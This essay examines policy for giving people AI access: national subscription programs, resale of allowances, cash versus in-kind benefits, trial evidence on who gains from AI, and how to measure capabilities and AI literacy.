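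An auction could be fair if the bidders had equal amounts to spend. In "What Is Equality? Part 2" (1981), the philosopher Ronald Dworkin imagined shipwreck survivors who divide an island's resources by bidding with equal numbers of clamshells. Afterward, no survivor prefers another's bundle to her own, because she could have bid for it. A government could similarly give every adult the same number of credits and auction a reserved block of computing capacity that only those credits could buy. Maria could save her credits for the month of her hearing. Companies would have to bid with money for the remaining capacity, since they would otherwise outbid everyone.

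### What governments already provide

Malta has gone furthest in giving residents a commercial subscription. Since May 2026, anyone aged 14 or over who completes a free course has been able to get a year of ChatGPT Plus or a Microsoft subscription that includes the AI assistant Copilot. The Government of Malta (2026) says the course takes about two hours. According to *Malta offers free ChatGPT Plus access to its citizens* (Min, 2026), applicants register through the national online identity system, so the state checks eligibility using records it already has.

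In the first seven weeks, more than 29,000 people started the program and 15,839 finished it and received a subscription, according to The Malta Independent's *More than 29,000 register for ‘AI għal Kulħadd’ programme* (2026). By early November, about 50,000 people had applied and 32,000 had completed the course, as Illum's *Il-Gvern jirrifjuta li jippubblika l-ftehim ma’ OpenAI minħabba informazzjoni kummerċjalment sensittiva* reports. NDTV gives Malta's population as roughly 574,250, so between 5% and 6% of residents had finished. That is quick for a new program but far from universal access, and more than a third of applicants hadn't completed the two-hour course.

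Nobody outside the deal can work out whether Malta got good value, or how much money residents could have received as cash instead. Expatax's *Malta Offers Eligible Residents a Free Year of ChatGPT Plus* puts the retail value at around €240 a year, which would make 32,000 subscriptions worth about €7.7 million. The government may have paid far less. Illum reports that the minister refused to publish the agreement with OpenAI, saying it contained commercially sensitive information, and offered to show it to one opposition member in confidence.

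South Korea promises its residents unlimited use of AI. *Why South Korea Is Giving 51 Million People Unlimited AI* (2026) describes a free chatbot and a public service agent for every resident, with the full launch due in December 2026. In August, the government named three groups of companies to run the service, according to TechSpot's *South Korea is giving its entire population free access to AI* (2026). Stan (2026), in *South Korea will give all 52 million citizens free AI access*, reports that the service will run through 2030. At least half of the models must be Korean, and each operator must send at least 30% of its AI use to Korean models built by other companies.

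The government planned to give each operator 256 B200 chips. Nam estimates how many people that would serve, assuming that each person asks four questions a day and gets 500-token answers, and that peak demand is six times the average.

- The chips produce 256 × 10,000 = 2.56 million tokens a second at full speed.
- To cope with the busiest time, average use can be only a sixth of that, or about 427,000 tokens a second.
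- Over a day, this comes to about 36.9 billion tokens.
- At 2,000 tokens per person, the chips can serve about 18.4 million people a day.

At the $4 rent assumed earlier, these chips would cost $9 million a year, or about 49 cents per user. The computing for simple chat is therefore very cheap. But if agents used a million tokens a day for each person, the same chips could serve only about 37,000 people. Nam also warns that some Korean models are several times larger than Llama 3.3, so each chip would serve fewer users. An operator that has promised unlimited use can't ration tokens when demand grows, but it can make people wait or move them to a smaller model unless its contract forbids it.

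Malaysia offers a much smaller benefit. In July 2026 its prime minister announced free AI subscriptions for 100,000 people aged 18 to 30, according to The Star's *Govt to offer free AI subscriptions for 100,000 youths, says PM* (2026). TMTPost's *马来西亚拟推出“全民人工智能计划”* reports that recipients must first complete a course and that the subscription lasts three months. The government added 100,000 places in October after a strong response, according to Abd. Halim's *100,000 lagi langganan AI percuma untuk anak muda* (2026).

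Universities and schools started earlier. In 2025 California State University agreed to pay OpenAI about $17 million to give more than 500,000 students and staff ChatGPT's university version for 18 months. That comes to less than $2 per person per month. In September 2025 Estonia began a program to bring AI tools to 20,000 secondary school students.

### Whether people may sell their allowance

Suppose Maria's neighbor rarely uses AI and would pay only $5 for an allowance that retails for $20. A small software company would pay her $16 for it. If she is allowed to sell it, she gets $16 in cash, and the government has indirectly given her money. If selling is banned, she keeps an allowance worth $5 to her, and both she and the company have a reason to break the rule.

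Resale also undermines the bulk discount, which is one of the best reasons to hand out AI use. Suppose a provider sells the government $20 allowances for $10 each. It can afford to do this partly because many recipients wouldn't have paid the full price. If recipients can resell their allowances, the provider's business customers will buy them for $16 and stop paying $20. The provider will then either insist on a resale ban or withdraw the discount. When people say they would have preferred cash, a government can defend the allowance by pointing to the discount or to their right to sell, but it probably can't offer both.

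Enforcing a ban against individuals would be intrusive. The neighbor could give the company her password, or run its jobs on her own account and send back the results. To distinguish the company's jobs from those for her own small business, someone would have to monitor where she logs in or read what she asks. Methods of counting use privately can enforce a monthly limit, but they can't show who a job was for.

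Food benefits suggest a less intrusive approach. The US Department of Agriculture estimated that recipients sold about 1.6% of food stamp benefits to shops for cash between 2015 and 2017. Its investigators look mainly for shops with suspicious sales patterns, so they don't need to watch what each family eats. A government could investigate companies that buy AI allowances in bulk and ignore a woman who uses hers to help her cousin with a job application. Allowances that expire each month would also be harder to collect and sell. But a company can send its work through thousands of borrowed accounts more easily than a shop can hide its sales, so people may sell a larger share of AI allowances than of food stamps.

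The government could reduce the temptation to sell allowances illegally by buying them back. If each allowance costs the government $10, it can let people choose between $20 worth of AI and $10 in cash at no extra cost. The neighbor would take the cash, because the allowance is worth only $5 to her. She could still sell it illegally for $16, but that would gain her only $6 over the buyback, compared with $11 over keeping the allowance if there were no buyback.

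### When is a service better than cash?

An AI allowance is worth as much as cash to someone who would have spent that much on AI anyway. If Maria already pays $20 a month for ChatGPT Plus, a free subscription saves her $20, which she can spend on rent. The choice between cash and AI matters for people who would have spent less on AI. Economists usually give three reasons for overriding these people's preference for cash, and each requires different evidence.

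One argument for giving people AI access instead of cash is that they may choose badly between the two. Someone who has never used a good AI model may not know what it could do for her. To support this argument, a government would need to show that people who would have taken the cash later think they were wrong. It could give one group AI access for six months and another group nothing, then offer both a choice between $10 in cash and a month of access. If many more people in the first group chose access, the second group was probably underestimating it. The test isn't perfect, because people who have used a service for six months may also find it hard to give up.

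Evidence from programs that provide other goods should make governments cautious. In "Testing Paternalism" (2014), the economist Jesse Cunha studied a Mexican program that randomly assigned villages to receive boxes of food or a similar amount of cash. Officials had chosen the food carefully, but women and children who got the boxes had only slightly different diets from those whose families got cash, and this made no meaningful difference to their health.

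**Other people benefit.** If Maria's reply to the eviction notice is clear and complete, the judge also saves time. On a larger scale, Meta argues that if everyone has AI that can find security weaknesses, every computer system becomes safer. To measure such effects, researchers would have to study people who didn't receive the allowance, for instance by giving it to some towns and comparing their crime or court delays with those in other towns. Some effects could be harmful. If AI makes weak claims easy to file, people with strong claims may wait longer for a hearing.

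**The government can provide AI access more cheaply.** This is the strongest of the three arguments, because a chip that serves 200 people at once costs each of them very little. Large buyers also get low prices. *Expanding AI access and cyber defense* describes a September 2026 agreement in which OpenAI cut its license fee for American public bodies from $15 per user per month to nothing and halved their usage charges. But a company may offer a low price to win customers and raise it once they depend on the product. The government would need to compare what it pays over several years with what people would have paid themselves, and publish both figures.

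Providing a service can also affect prices for everyone else. In "The Price Effects of Cash Versus In-Kind Transfers" (2019), Cunha, Giacomo De Giorgi and Seema Jayachandran found that food prices fell by about 4% in villages where the same Mexican program delivered boxes, because the deliveries increased the supply of food. Cash had almost no effect on prices. By the same logic, South Korea adds computing capacity by supplying chips, at least if the companies wouldn't have bought those chips anyway. A government that buys tokens from existing providers adds only demand, which may raise the price that small businesses pay if computing capacity is scarce.

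### Access as a source of independence

The most ambitious argument for AI access is that it preserves people's agency, their ability to start projects and act on their own plans. Even with a good income from cash or shares, the argument goes, people could become spectators in an economy where machines do the work and a few companies decide what the machines work on. People who can direct powerful AI can still start a business, design a device or challenge an official. Meta also argues that people with strong AI tools can check the power of companies and governments.

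Cash would work as well as tokens if people could buy the AI tools they needed. The agency argument for tokens therefore depends on cases where they can't, either because companies sell scarce capacity to their biggest customers first or because they refuse to sell the most powerful systems to the public. Frazier says the largest corporations already get additional tokens ahead of small businesses. But having tokens doesn't get Maria served sooner unless the government's contract reserves capacity for people like her. And if a company suspends her account by mistake, she can't use her remaining tokens until someone restores it. So the argument supports guaranteed terms of service, including reserved capacity and a right to appeal, more than it supports any particular number of tokens.

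It is also hard to reconcile with the limits that companies propose. Under Lehane's version, people would get useful AI but have no claim to the most advanced systems. There may be good safety reasons for this. But although ordinary people would have more power than they did before, they could lose power relative to the companies that keep those systems for themselves.

Dependence on the provider is another problem. A reply to Zuckerberg, also headed *The Future is for Everyone*, argues that "a terminal connected to the king's computer" doesn't distribute the kingdom, because the company would still own the machines, write the rules and decide on updates. Matt Lane of Fight for the Future, a digital rights group, told Fortune (2026) that only Meta would benefit if everyone used its systems, although he agreed with Zuckerberg that open-source AI is important. When a company publishes a model's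 weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, other firms can run the model too, so no single provider can cut Maria off from it. Axios reports that Meta planned to release the weights of two of its models.

A contract can also reduce dependence by guaranteeing people a free choice of provider, as Frazier suggests, and the right to move their data, as Lehane suggests. Tech Policy Press goes further, proposing public computing capacity and rules, like those for railroads and telephone networks, that would stop companies from discriminating among customers. South Korea's preference for Korean models makes the country less dependent on American companies, but residents still depend on the operators their government chose. A resident might hesitate, for example, to ask a state-backed chatbot for help fighting a tax bill.

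Critics also object that an allowance subsidizes the companies whose gains it is meant to share. In Malta, thousands of people will finish their free year used to ChatGPT and with their conversations stored there, and OpenAI can then ask them to pay. Letting people choose their provider avoids subsidizing just one company but still subsidizes the industry. A government should be especially careful if companies may pay what they owe by providing AI access instead of money. Suppose a $20 subscription costs a company $5 to provide. If the government counts it as a $20 payment, the company spends $5 to settle a $20 debt.

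The simplest objection to an unlimited plan is that people who don't use AI get nothing from it. Nam reports a government estimate that about 23 million South Koreans, or 44.5% of the population, use generative AI. Some of the rest may start once it is free, and the South Korean service is aimed mainly at people who are unfamiliar with AI. But someone who runs agents all day could still receive thousands of times as much computing as someone who asks an occasional question, and the occasional user wouldn't be compensated for the difference. With equal credits and a buyback, even someone who never opens the app would receive $10 a month.

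## Testing whether access helps the people who receive it

Equal credits would give everyone the same amount of AI, but some people might get much more help from it than others, as Sen's argument about conversion would predict. If weaker users gain at least as much as stronger ones, a government that hands out access can reasonably expect people to become able to do more. If weaker users gain nothing or end up worse off, access can't substitute for a capability. Researchers have tested who benefits by giving AI to randomly chosen people and comparing them with people who didn't get it.

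### Business advice in Kenya

*The Uneven Impact of Generative AI on Entrepreneurial Performance* (Otis, Clarke and colleagues, 2024) studied 640 small business owners in Kenya, some of whom sold food or washed cars. Half could ask an AI adviser for help over WhatsApp, and the other half got a standard business guide. The trial ran from May to November 2023 and used GPT-4, which is much weaker than today's models. According to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *How AI Helps the Best and Hurts the Rest*, 80% of the owners had never used generative AI.

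The published version, *The Uneven Impact of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Entrepreneurial Performance*, reports no statistically significant average effect on revenue or profit. But owners whose businesses had been struggling did nearly 10% worse with the adviser, while those whose businesses had been doing well may have gained more than 15%. If the two groups were the same size, these effects would average to a gain of about 2.5%, which is hard to detect in small firms whose income varies a lot. Each group's figure comes from only part of the sample, so the evidence that the groups differed is stronger than the evidence for either figure.

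The stronger and weaker business owners asked similar questions and got similar advice, but they acted on different parts of it. *Generative AI Use in Entrepreneurship* (2026), a review of the field, reports that stronger owners were more likely to follow advice specific to their business, while weaker owners tended to follow generic recommendations. Cutting prices, for example, is common advice that can ruin a shop with thin margins. Checking only whether the service was delivered would have revealed no problem, because both groups received the same service.

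*Mapping AI into Production*, a more recent trial, used leading models, which might give less generic advice. It covers 515 high-growth startups, all of which received usage credits, access to the models and technical training, according to the Digital Data Design Institute at Harvard. A randomly chosen group also learned how other firms had reorganized their work around AI. Those firms found 44% more uses for AI, completed 12% more tasks and earned 1.9 times as much revenue as the others. Since every firm had access, the difference between the groups came from knowing where to use it. The revenue gains were again largest at the top, among firms at or above the 90th percentile.

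### Tasks where weaker people gained most

The pattern can reverse when AI is able to do most of a task itself. Cruces, Fernández Meijide and colleagues (2026), in *Does generative AI narrow education-based productivity gaps?*, gave 1,174 Argentine adults a short business exercise in late 2025. Participants read an email from an imaginary boss, used several documents to work out what was going wrong, and wrote a reply. A randomly chosen group could use an assistant based on GPT-4.1.

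The assistant raised the scores of less educated participants by 1.24 standard deviations and those of more educated participants by 0.83. A gain of one standard deviation, a measure of how widely scores vary, would typically move an average person above about 84% of the comparison group. The gap between the two groups shrank by three-quarters, from 0.55 to 0.14 standard deviations. Some of the gap remained because more educated participants used the assistant somewhat better, for instance by writing more detailed requests.

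Participants then answered questions without AI. Less educated participants who had used the assistant did slightly better (by 0.17 standard deviations) than those who hadn't, so they hadn't just copied its answers. But the exercise took about 20 minutes. Everyone in the trial also had a computer and at least a high school diploma, so it left out many of the people an allowance would most need to help.

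Earlier trials with weaker models mostly found the same pattern. According to a summary by Cruces and colleagues, an AI assistant helped 5,172 customer-support agents resolve 15% more issues an hour on average, while novices resolved 30% to 34% more. Among 758 consultants, those who started in the bottom half improved by about 43% and those in the top half by 17%. *Generative AI in Action* (2026), a field experiment at the Chinese online retailer Alibaba, found that AI made some of the best agents slower to respond while resolving a problem, and their customers were more likely to contact support again right away.

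These results may be compatible with the Kenyan ones because the tasks differed. Answering an eviction notice is like the Argentine exercise, since Maria has a document, a deadline and one letter to write. Running her taqueria is more like the Kenyan trial, since she has to judge which suggestions suit her customers and street. The trials also differed in their participants, countries and models, so this explanation still needs a direct test.

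Even when AI improves someone's work, the outcome may not change. Maria might write a much better letter and still lose her home. NPR's *This AI tool promises a 'second sight of eyes' to clinicians* (2026) describes a trial in which an AI tool checked clinicians' notes, covering nearly 10,000 patient encounters at 16 Kenyan clinics. One clinician credits the tool with catching a baby's heart defect. But *AI-Assisted Clinical Decision Support Shows No Benefit Over Standard Care* (Pkhakadze, 2026) reports that the trial found no overall benefit.

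### Help with learning

If people are to become more able to act for themselves, what they can do without AI matters. The best-known warning comes from a trial with nearly 1,000 high school students in Turkey, some of whom practiced math with GPT-4. According to Knowledge at Wharton, one group used an ordinary chatbot, another used a version with teacher input that gave hints instead of answers, and the third had only traditional materials such as textbooks.

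The ordinary chatbot raised students' practice scores, but when they lost access to it, their grades were 17% lower than those of students who had never had it. The version that gave hints largely avoided this loss. PsyPost's *Unrestricted generative AI harms high school math learning* reports that most students with the ordinary chatbot simply asked it for the answer, and that the chatbot was right only 51% of the time.

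Current models would make far fewer mistakes on school math, but students who copy a correct answer may not learn much either. A larger trial at the University of Maryland in fall 2025 suggests that wrong answers are not the only problem. In *The Effects of Access to a Course-Integrated AI Tutor on Student Performance*, Liu, Sweet and colleagues randomly assigned 30 instructors, who taught 2,379 students, to courses with or without a GPT-4o tutor that drew on course materials.

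In comparisons between sections of the same course, students with the tutor got final grades 0.37 standard deviations lower and took part much less in online coursework. Across all courses, grades were 0.29 standard deviations lower, though this result is less certain. The estimated drop in grades was more than twice as large for students who were the first in their families to attend college. About 74% of requests to the tutor asked for information, explanations or solutions, and fewer than 1% asked for feedback on the student's own work.

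With only 30 instructors, chance differences in their teaching could have affected the results. Students in the comparison group could also use ChatGPT on their own, so the trial measured the effect of adding an official tutor, not the effect of having any access to AI.

Other trials have found that students learn more with AI. Contractor and Reyes (2026), in *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, asked undergraduates to study an unfamiliar topic and write an essay, with or without AI. Those with AI scored higher on a test they took without it, and a smaller gain remained a week later. The gain lasted for students who used AI as a tutor and faded for those who had it write for them. Students chose how to use it, so those who used it as a tutor may also have been more motivated.

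Guidance from teachers may help students benefit from AI. In *From Chalkboards to Chatbots*, De Simone, Tiberti and colleagues tested a six-week after-school program in Nigeria in which secondary students practiced English with Microsoft Copilot, then powered by GPT-4. The program raised their scores by 0.31 standard deviations on the whole test and by 0.23 in English. According to ICTworks, teachers suggested an opening prompt, helped students during the session and led a short reflection at the end. But the comparison group didn't attend an after-school program, so some of the gain may have come from the extra study time and the teachers' attention.

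Giving learners diagrams also shows promise as a cheaper form of guidance. In *Generative AI and the Productivity Divide*, Anand and Idan (2026) had people teach themselves a technical subject with or without AI. People who were good at working with AI gained a great deal, while others gained little or did worse. Diagrams of how the ideas fitted together made the results less unequal.

In *Improving Entrepreneurial Skills by Practicing with AI* (2026), students who practiced with an AI tool scored 67.6% on a business plan, compared with 60.5% for the other students. This result is encouraging but not strong enough to guide policy. The comparison covered only 52 students, too few to show reliably whether weaker students gained as much as stronger ones.

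### Who uses AI now

AI use still rises steeply with income and education. USAFacts' *How many Americans are using AI — and how?* (2026) gives Census Bureau figures from June 2025 for people who said someone in their household had used AI in the previous two months.

| Group of US adults | Household had used AI |
|---|---|
| Household income under $25,000 | 40.2% |
| Household income of $150,000 or more | 76.7% |
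| Did not finish high school | 29.6% |
| High school diploma or equivalent | 46.1% |
| Unemployed | 44.1% |
| Employed | 66.7% |

These figures don't show that low income stops people from using AI. Free chatbots are widely available, and people with higher incomes more often have office jobs in which AI is useful. Larger households are also more likely to include a user. An allowance would pay for better models, but it wouldn't change someone's job or teach them what to ask.

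AI use is growing so quickly that surveys soon go out of date. In February 2026, about half of American adults said they ever used chatbots, up from a third in 2024, according to Pew Research Center's *About half of U.S. adults now use AI chatbots*, although Pew had changed its question. In May, *Human Purpose in Peril* (Rainie and Anderson, 2026) found that 65% had used a language model in the past week, but its question differed from Pew's, so the gap between the two figures doesn't measure growth. Edelman's *Near-daily AI use among US adults has more than doubled* found that the share who used AI at least six days a week rose from 8% in March to 19% in August.

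About 2% of American households had an AI subscription, according to PNC Bank card data cited in *Everyone Says They Use AI. Almost Nobody Pays For It* (Illingworth, 2026). An allowance for paid AI access would therefore give most people something they don't already buy.

AI use also varies widely between countries. Microsoft estimated that in the second half of 2025, about 25% of working-age people in the Global North used generative AI, compared with 14% in the Global South. The same allowance wouldn't necessarily help people equally in both regions. GiveDirectly's *The robots work at night* (2026) reports that in rural Rwanda, models handled Kinyarwanda inconsistently, voice features were unreliable, and answers were less useful in villages than in the capital.

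### Comparing access with cash

Even if a trial finds large benefits from AI access, people might have been better off with money. To find out, a government could randomly assign people to receive cash, access, or access with training, and spend the same amount on each person. A fourth group that receives nothing during the trial would show whether any of the three helps.

| Group | What each person gets over a year | Government's cost |
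|---|---|---|
| Cash | $240 | $240 |
| Access | AI use that costs the government $240 | $240 |
| Access with training | $180 of AI use and $60 of training | $240 |
| Comparison | Nothing until the trial ends | $0 |

The third group's training has to come out of the same budget, or that group might do better just because it received more. If the government gets AI at half price, the access group should receive $480 worth at retail prices, because the discount is one of the main arguments for providing access.

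Researchers would measure the same outcomes in every group: income, savings, well-being, and how well people answer a sample official letter with and without AI. They should publish this list and how much each outcome counts before the trial starts. Otherwise the government could pick whichever outcome favored the good it already wanted to provide.

In one trial, whether phones helped more than cash depended on the outcome measured. *Smartphone Ownership, Economic Empowerment And Women's Property Rights* (Roessler, Kumar and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment with 1,500 married women in Malawi who had no mobile phone. Some got a smartphone and training, some got the phone's value in cash, and some got nothing. BIGD's *Closing the Mobile Gender Gap* reports that the phone groups ended up 0.40 standard deviations ahead of the cash group in digital skills, but that cash brought a significant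 economic improvement in the first year.

*Hold the Phone* (Barboni, Bhattacharya and colleagues, 2024) found that many women in India lost ownership of phones a program had given them, and that men used the new phones. Nearly three-quarters of the women who got phones no longer had them after 32 months, mostly because the phones had broken. An AI account can't break in the same way, but a husband could still take over his wife's allowance. Researchers running a trial should therefore ask recipients who has been using the allowance.

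Researchers can compare programs at equal cost by copying a method used in Rwanda. McIntosh and Zeitlin (2022), in *Skills and Liquidity Barriers to Youth Employment*, randomly assigned 1,848 underemployed young people to job training, cash, both or neither. They also varied the amount of cash, which let them estimate the effect of a payment that cost exactly as much as the training. After three and a half years, the two programs had similar effects at equal cost, except that training improved business knowledge slightly more. People who got both showed no extra benefit from the combination. A government therefore shouldn't assume, without testing, that training will make AI access more valuable.

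No completed trial seems to have compared AI access with cash in this way. GiveDirectly has come closest, by offering a chatbot to Rwandans who received its usual grants of about $1,000. By April 2026, 832 of them had used it to ask about business, sick children and family conflicts. The charity hasn't yet reported any effect on their incomes. It first wants to find the best prompts and will then compare cash with cash plus the chatbot, according to its *What 21,000 WhatsApp messages reveal about AI utility*. That comparison will show whether the chatbot adds anything, but to learn whether it is worth its cost, GiveDirectly would also need a group that receives the cost of the chatbot as extra cash.

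J-PAL's *LLM-Powered Digital Advisory Services for Agripreneurs and Smallholders* describes a separate Kenyan trial of AI advice for farmers, which is running a pilot until January 2027. The full trial will have three groups, none of which will receive cash.

A government could afford to run its own trial. Suppose half of the comparison group can answer the sample letter correctly, and the government wants a good chance of detecting a rise to 60%. By the usual statistical standards, it would need about 390 people in each group. To measure the effect separately for weak and strong readers, it would need 390 of each in every group, or about 3,100 people across the four groups. The benefits would cost roughly $560,000, compared with $2.4 billion a year for the full allowance. Surveys and staff would add to the cost, and the government would have to repeat the trial as models changed.

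### When a delivery check is enough

If a government promises only access and lets people take cash instead, it usually needs to check only that the access was delivered. People who get little from AI can take the money, so the government doesn't have to find out why AI helps them so little.

An organization that provides AI access needs to check the results if it claims that access enables people to do something, particularly if it uses that claim to justify cutting other help. Suppose it closes a legal aid office because every tenant now has an AI model. It should then test whether a random sample of consenting tenants can answer an eviction notice, and compare them with similar tenants who can still see a legal adviser. Schools and business programs also need to check results, because trials have found that access can leave some people worse off.

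The government should publish separate results for people who started out weaker, since a good average could hide the kind of losses that appeared in Kenya. If those people do badly, the government can add training, switch to a tool that gives hints, or bring back a human adviser for everyone who wants one. But if it has promised Maria that she will be able to answer her notice, testing a sample that didn't include her isn't enough, because the results can't show whether she can.

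## Measuring what people are able to do

To find out whether Maria can answer an eviction notice, an official could hand her one and read her reply. A government that promises capabilities to ten million people has a harder task. It has to choose which abilities count, find an observable proxy for each, set minimum levels, and combine the results. People who agree on the facts can still disagree about each of these choices.

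### Who chooses the list

Martha Nussbaum, who developed the capability approach alongside Sen, has written a list of ten capabilities. *Are Capabilities Compatible with Political Liberalism?*, which compares her views with Sen's and Rawls's, gives them as life; bodily health; bodily integrity; senses, imagination and thought; emotions; practical reason; affiliation; other species; play; and control over one's environment. Nussbaum thinks a society fails in basic justice if it leaves anyone below a minimum on any of them, however well that person does on the rest. She is willing to revise the list, but she defends it with arguments about human dignity rather than a vote.

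Sen declines to fix a list of capabilities because he wants each society to choose its own through public discussion. A farming region could choose differently from a city, and either could revise its list as AI changes what people need. But someone has to organize the discussion, and people with little time or confidence are the least likely to join in. A majority that has no trouble with official letters might never think to list the ability to deal with them.

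Rawls worried that capabilities would turn one idea of a good life into public policy, and Nussbaum's list shows how this could happen. She counts reproductive choice as part of bodily integrity, a view the Catholic Church rejects. She also includes play, although the Puritans didn't regard leisure as a good. Her defenders can reply that a capability is only an opportunity, so nobody has to play. But a Puritan would still have to pay for other people's playgrounds, and could reasonably ask why his taxes don't fund chapels. Public discussion doesn't remove this problem, because the outcome also binds people who argued against it.

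A government could avoid much of the dispute over which abilities to measure by choosing those that people need to deal with its own institutions. Whatever their religious beliefs, people need to be able to understand an eviction notice, dispute a tax bill and challenge an automated decision. Such a list leaves out most of what makes life worth living, so people with different ideas of a good life could accept it.

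Researchers often choose what to measure for more practical reasons. MPPN's *How is it Calculated?*, a guide from a network of officials who measure poverty, describes five common methods of choosing: consulting the people concerned, adopting a list that already has public standing, relying on theory or the researcher's own assumptions, studying what people value, and using whatever data exist. Using existing data is tempting because it is convenient. If a country's surveys record how many years people spent at school but not whether they can read a letter, the country will probably end up measuring years of schooling.

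### From five abilities to one number

For the remaining steps, the economists Alkire and Foster (2008), in *Counting and Multidimensional Poverty Measurement*, proposed a method that many governments now use to measure poverty. Suppose interviewers find out whether each of 1,000 adults can:

- understand a two-page official letter
- get to an appointment ten miles away
- pay an unexpected bill of $400
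- see a doctor within a week
- spot a serious mistake in an AI model's answer

Each item contains a threshold, such as two pages or $400, that separates people who have the ability from people who lack it. The interviewers have to ask the same person about all five, because the method counts how many shortfalls fall on one person. Her score is

c = w₁d₁ + w₂d₂ + w₃d₃ + w₄d₄ + w₅d₅

where d is 1 for an ability she lacks and 0 for one she has, and the weights w add up to 1. With equal weights, each missing ability adds 0.2. The government then sets another cutoff, for the score as a whole. If the cutoff is two missing abilities, anyone who scores at least 0.4 counts as deprived.

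Suppose the survey produces these results.

| Abilities a person lacks | Number of people | Total shortfalls |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 450 | 0 |
| 1 | 250 | 250 |
| 2 | 180 | 360 |
| 3 | 90 | 270 |
| 4 | 30 | 120 |

At a cutoff of two, 300 people count as deprived, so the headcount H is 0.30. Together they have 750 shortfalls, an average of 2.5 out of five, so the intensity A is 0.50. The index multiplies them:

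M₀ = H × A = 0.30 × 0.50 = 0.15

The headcount alone would miss some improvements. If a course restored one ability to each of the 90 people who lack three, they would still lack two and H would stay at 0.30, but the index would fall to 0.132.

The cutoff has a large effect on who counts.

| Cutoff | People who count | H | A | Index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One missing ability | 550 | 0.55 | 0.36 | 0.20 |
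| Two | 300 | 0.30 | 0.50 | 0.15 |
| Three | 120 | 0.12 | 0.65 | 0.078 |

Nussbaum thinks a shortfall in any one capability is an injustice, which implies the first row. A finance minister might prefer the third. The survey can't settle which is right. Alkire, Foster and colleagues say in *Multidimensional Poverty Measurement and Analysis* that choices like this are value judgments for whoever uses the method.

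Changing the weights can change who counts even if the total number of people counted hardly changes. Suppose Maria lacks only the ability to understand official letters, while her neighbor can't get to appointments or pay a $400 bill. With equal weights, Maria scores 0.2 and doesn't count, while her neighbor scores 0.4 and does. If the government decides that understanding letters matters most, it might give that ability a weight of 0.4 and each of the others 0.15. Maria then scores 0.4 and counts, while her neighbor scores 0.3 and no longer does.

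The threshold for each item also affects the results. If the test used a one-line appointment reminder instead of a two-page letter, Maria might pass it. MPPN suggests calculating the results with several cutoffs to see whether the conclusions hold. A government could do the same with weights and publish its choices before it collects the data.

### Asking people about their own lives

ICECAP-A, a questionnaire from British health economists, covers life as a whole, whereas the yes-or-no items above are narrow. Al-Janabi, Flynn and Coast built it by interviewing 36 adults about what mattered to them and grouping the answers under five headings: stability, attachment, autonomy, achievement and enjoyment (*Development of a self-report measure of capability wellbeing for adults*, 2011). People choose one of four statements under each heading. For autonomy, these range from "I am able to be completely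 independent" to "I am unable to be at all independent".

The researchers improved the wording by going back to 18 of the interviewees. "Stability" made some of them think of mental instability, so the questionnaire uses "settled and secure" instead. But the researchers still decided what belonged on the list. Several interviewees cared about the kind of world they lived in, and one brought up prisoners held at Guantanamo without trial. The researchers left these concerns out because they wanted to measure personal well-being. Elizabeth Anderson thinks people need the abilities of equal citizens, and someone who shares her view would have kept some of these concerns.

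The weights came from a separate study of public preferences, according to the University of Bristol's *ICECAP-A* page. The score runs from 0 for no capability to 1 for full capability. For *An investigation of the construct validity of the ICECAP-A capability measure*, Al-Janabi, Peters and colleagues (2012) gave the questionnaire to 418 British adults to test whether it measures what it should. About 9% said they could have little or no love, friendship and support, and 29% said they could achieve and progress in few or no aspects of their lives.

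The researchers had predicted 97 links between the answers and people's circumstances, and they found about 69% of them. For example, people with jobs and higher incomes generally reported more capability. Scores also rose with agreement that "I can do the things in life I want to do". Their correlation with that statement was 0.54, compared with 0.44 for a standard health questionnaire and 0.30 for a question about happiness. This is some evidence that ICECAP-A measures freedom and not just good health or good mood, although only the difference from the happiness question was statistically clear.

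A government couldn't work out from a score of 0.7 what to do for Maria, because she might be short of money, friends or sleep. The questionnaire is better suited to comparing groups, such as people who received cash and people who received AI access in the kind of trial discussed in the previous section.

### Testing whether people can use AI

A government that promises people will be able to use AI well needs a measure specific to that ability. Researchers call this ability AI literacy, and most of their questionnaires ask people to rate themselves. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) cites a review that found 16 AI literacy scales, only three of which tested performance.

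Self-ratings are a poor substitute for a test. *Beyond AI Literacy* (2026) combined three comparisons of self-ratings with test scores and found a correlation of 0.055, which is close to zero. All three came from one research program, so the true figure could be higher, but *How to Assess AI Literacy* (Zhang, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) also reports a mismatch. In *Teaching Students to Question the Machine* (2026), a workshop improved how students handled a language model in a science task but barely changed their self-ratings. A government that judged the workshop by those ratings could have canceled it despite the improvement.

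Knowledge tests cover what AI is and how it behaves. They are harder to bluff, but a person can know that AI models make things up and still fail to notice when one does. Watching people work with AI measures the ability more directly, but if the model could have done the whole task alone, a good result may show only that the person had a good model. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* finds this problem in many current research tests.

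If a government promised that Maria could answer her notice, it needn't care whether she or an AI model wrote the letter, as long as she will still have the model when the next notice comes. If it promised that she could supervise a model, the test should include a wrong deadline in the model's answer and record whether she catches it. *Beyond AI Literacy* recommends keeping separate scores for knowledge, oversight, reliance on AI and practical performance. In a combined score, a high mark for knowledge could hide a habit of accepting whatever the model writes.

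The largest planned test is Media and Artificial Intelligence Literacy, which the OECD, an organization of mostly rich countries, will add to its PISA survey of 15-year-olds in 2029. ACER, the Australian research council that will run the survey, says it will cover more than 90 countries and economies. *Navigating an Evolving Digital World* (Vargas-Madriz, Piacentini and colleagues, 2026) presents a first draft with five areas: finding and using digital content, evaluating it, creating it, working with others, and acting ethically. Students will answer short questions and work through longer tasks in simulated browsers, chats and AI tools. In one sample task, they look at images, identify which are advertisements or AI-generated, and explain why.

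The draft sometimes grades what students choose to do as well as what they are able to do. One task asks students in which situations they would use a chatbot. At the top level for working with others, a student's online activity should include "attempting to promote transparency, inclusivity, and social justice". A student could be excellent at working with others online without wanting to promote any of these. The objection to Nussbaum's list also applies here. The levels are preliminary, so the OECD could still answer the objection by scoring the skill separately from the cause it serves.

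### Is AI literacy a primary good?

One philosophical argument goes further and supports adding AI literacy to Rawls's list of primary goods. Rawls thought citizens need two moral powers: a sense of justice, and the ability to form and pursue their own idea of a good life. Algorithms now choose much of the news that people see and help decide who gets a job interview. Someone who doesn't understand this may misjudge public questions, or drift toward goals that a recommendation system promoted. So people need AI literacy to exercise both powers, whatever they want from life.

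Avoiding AI offers little protection from its effects. A woman who has never used a chatbot may still miss out on a job because software rejected her application. In this respect, AI literacy is more all-purpose than an allowance of tokens.

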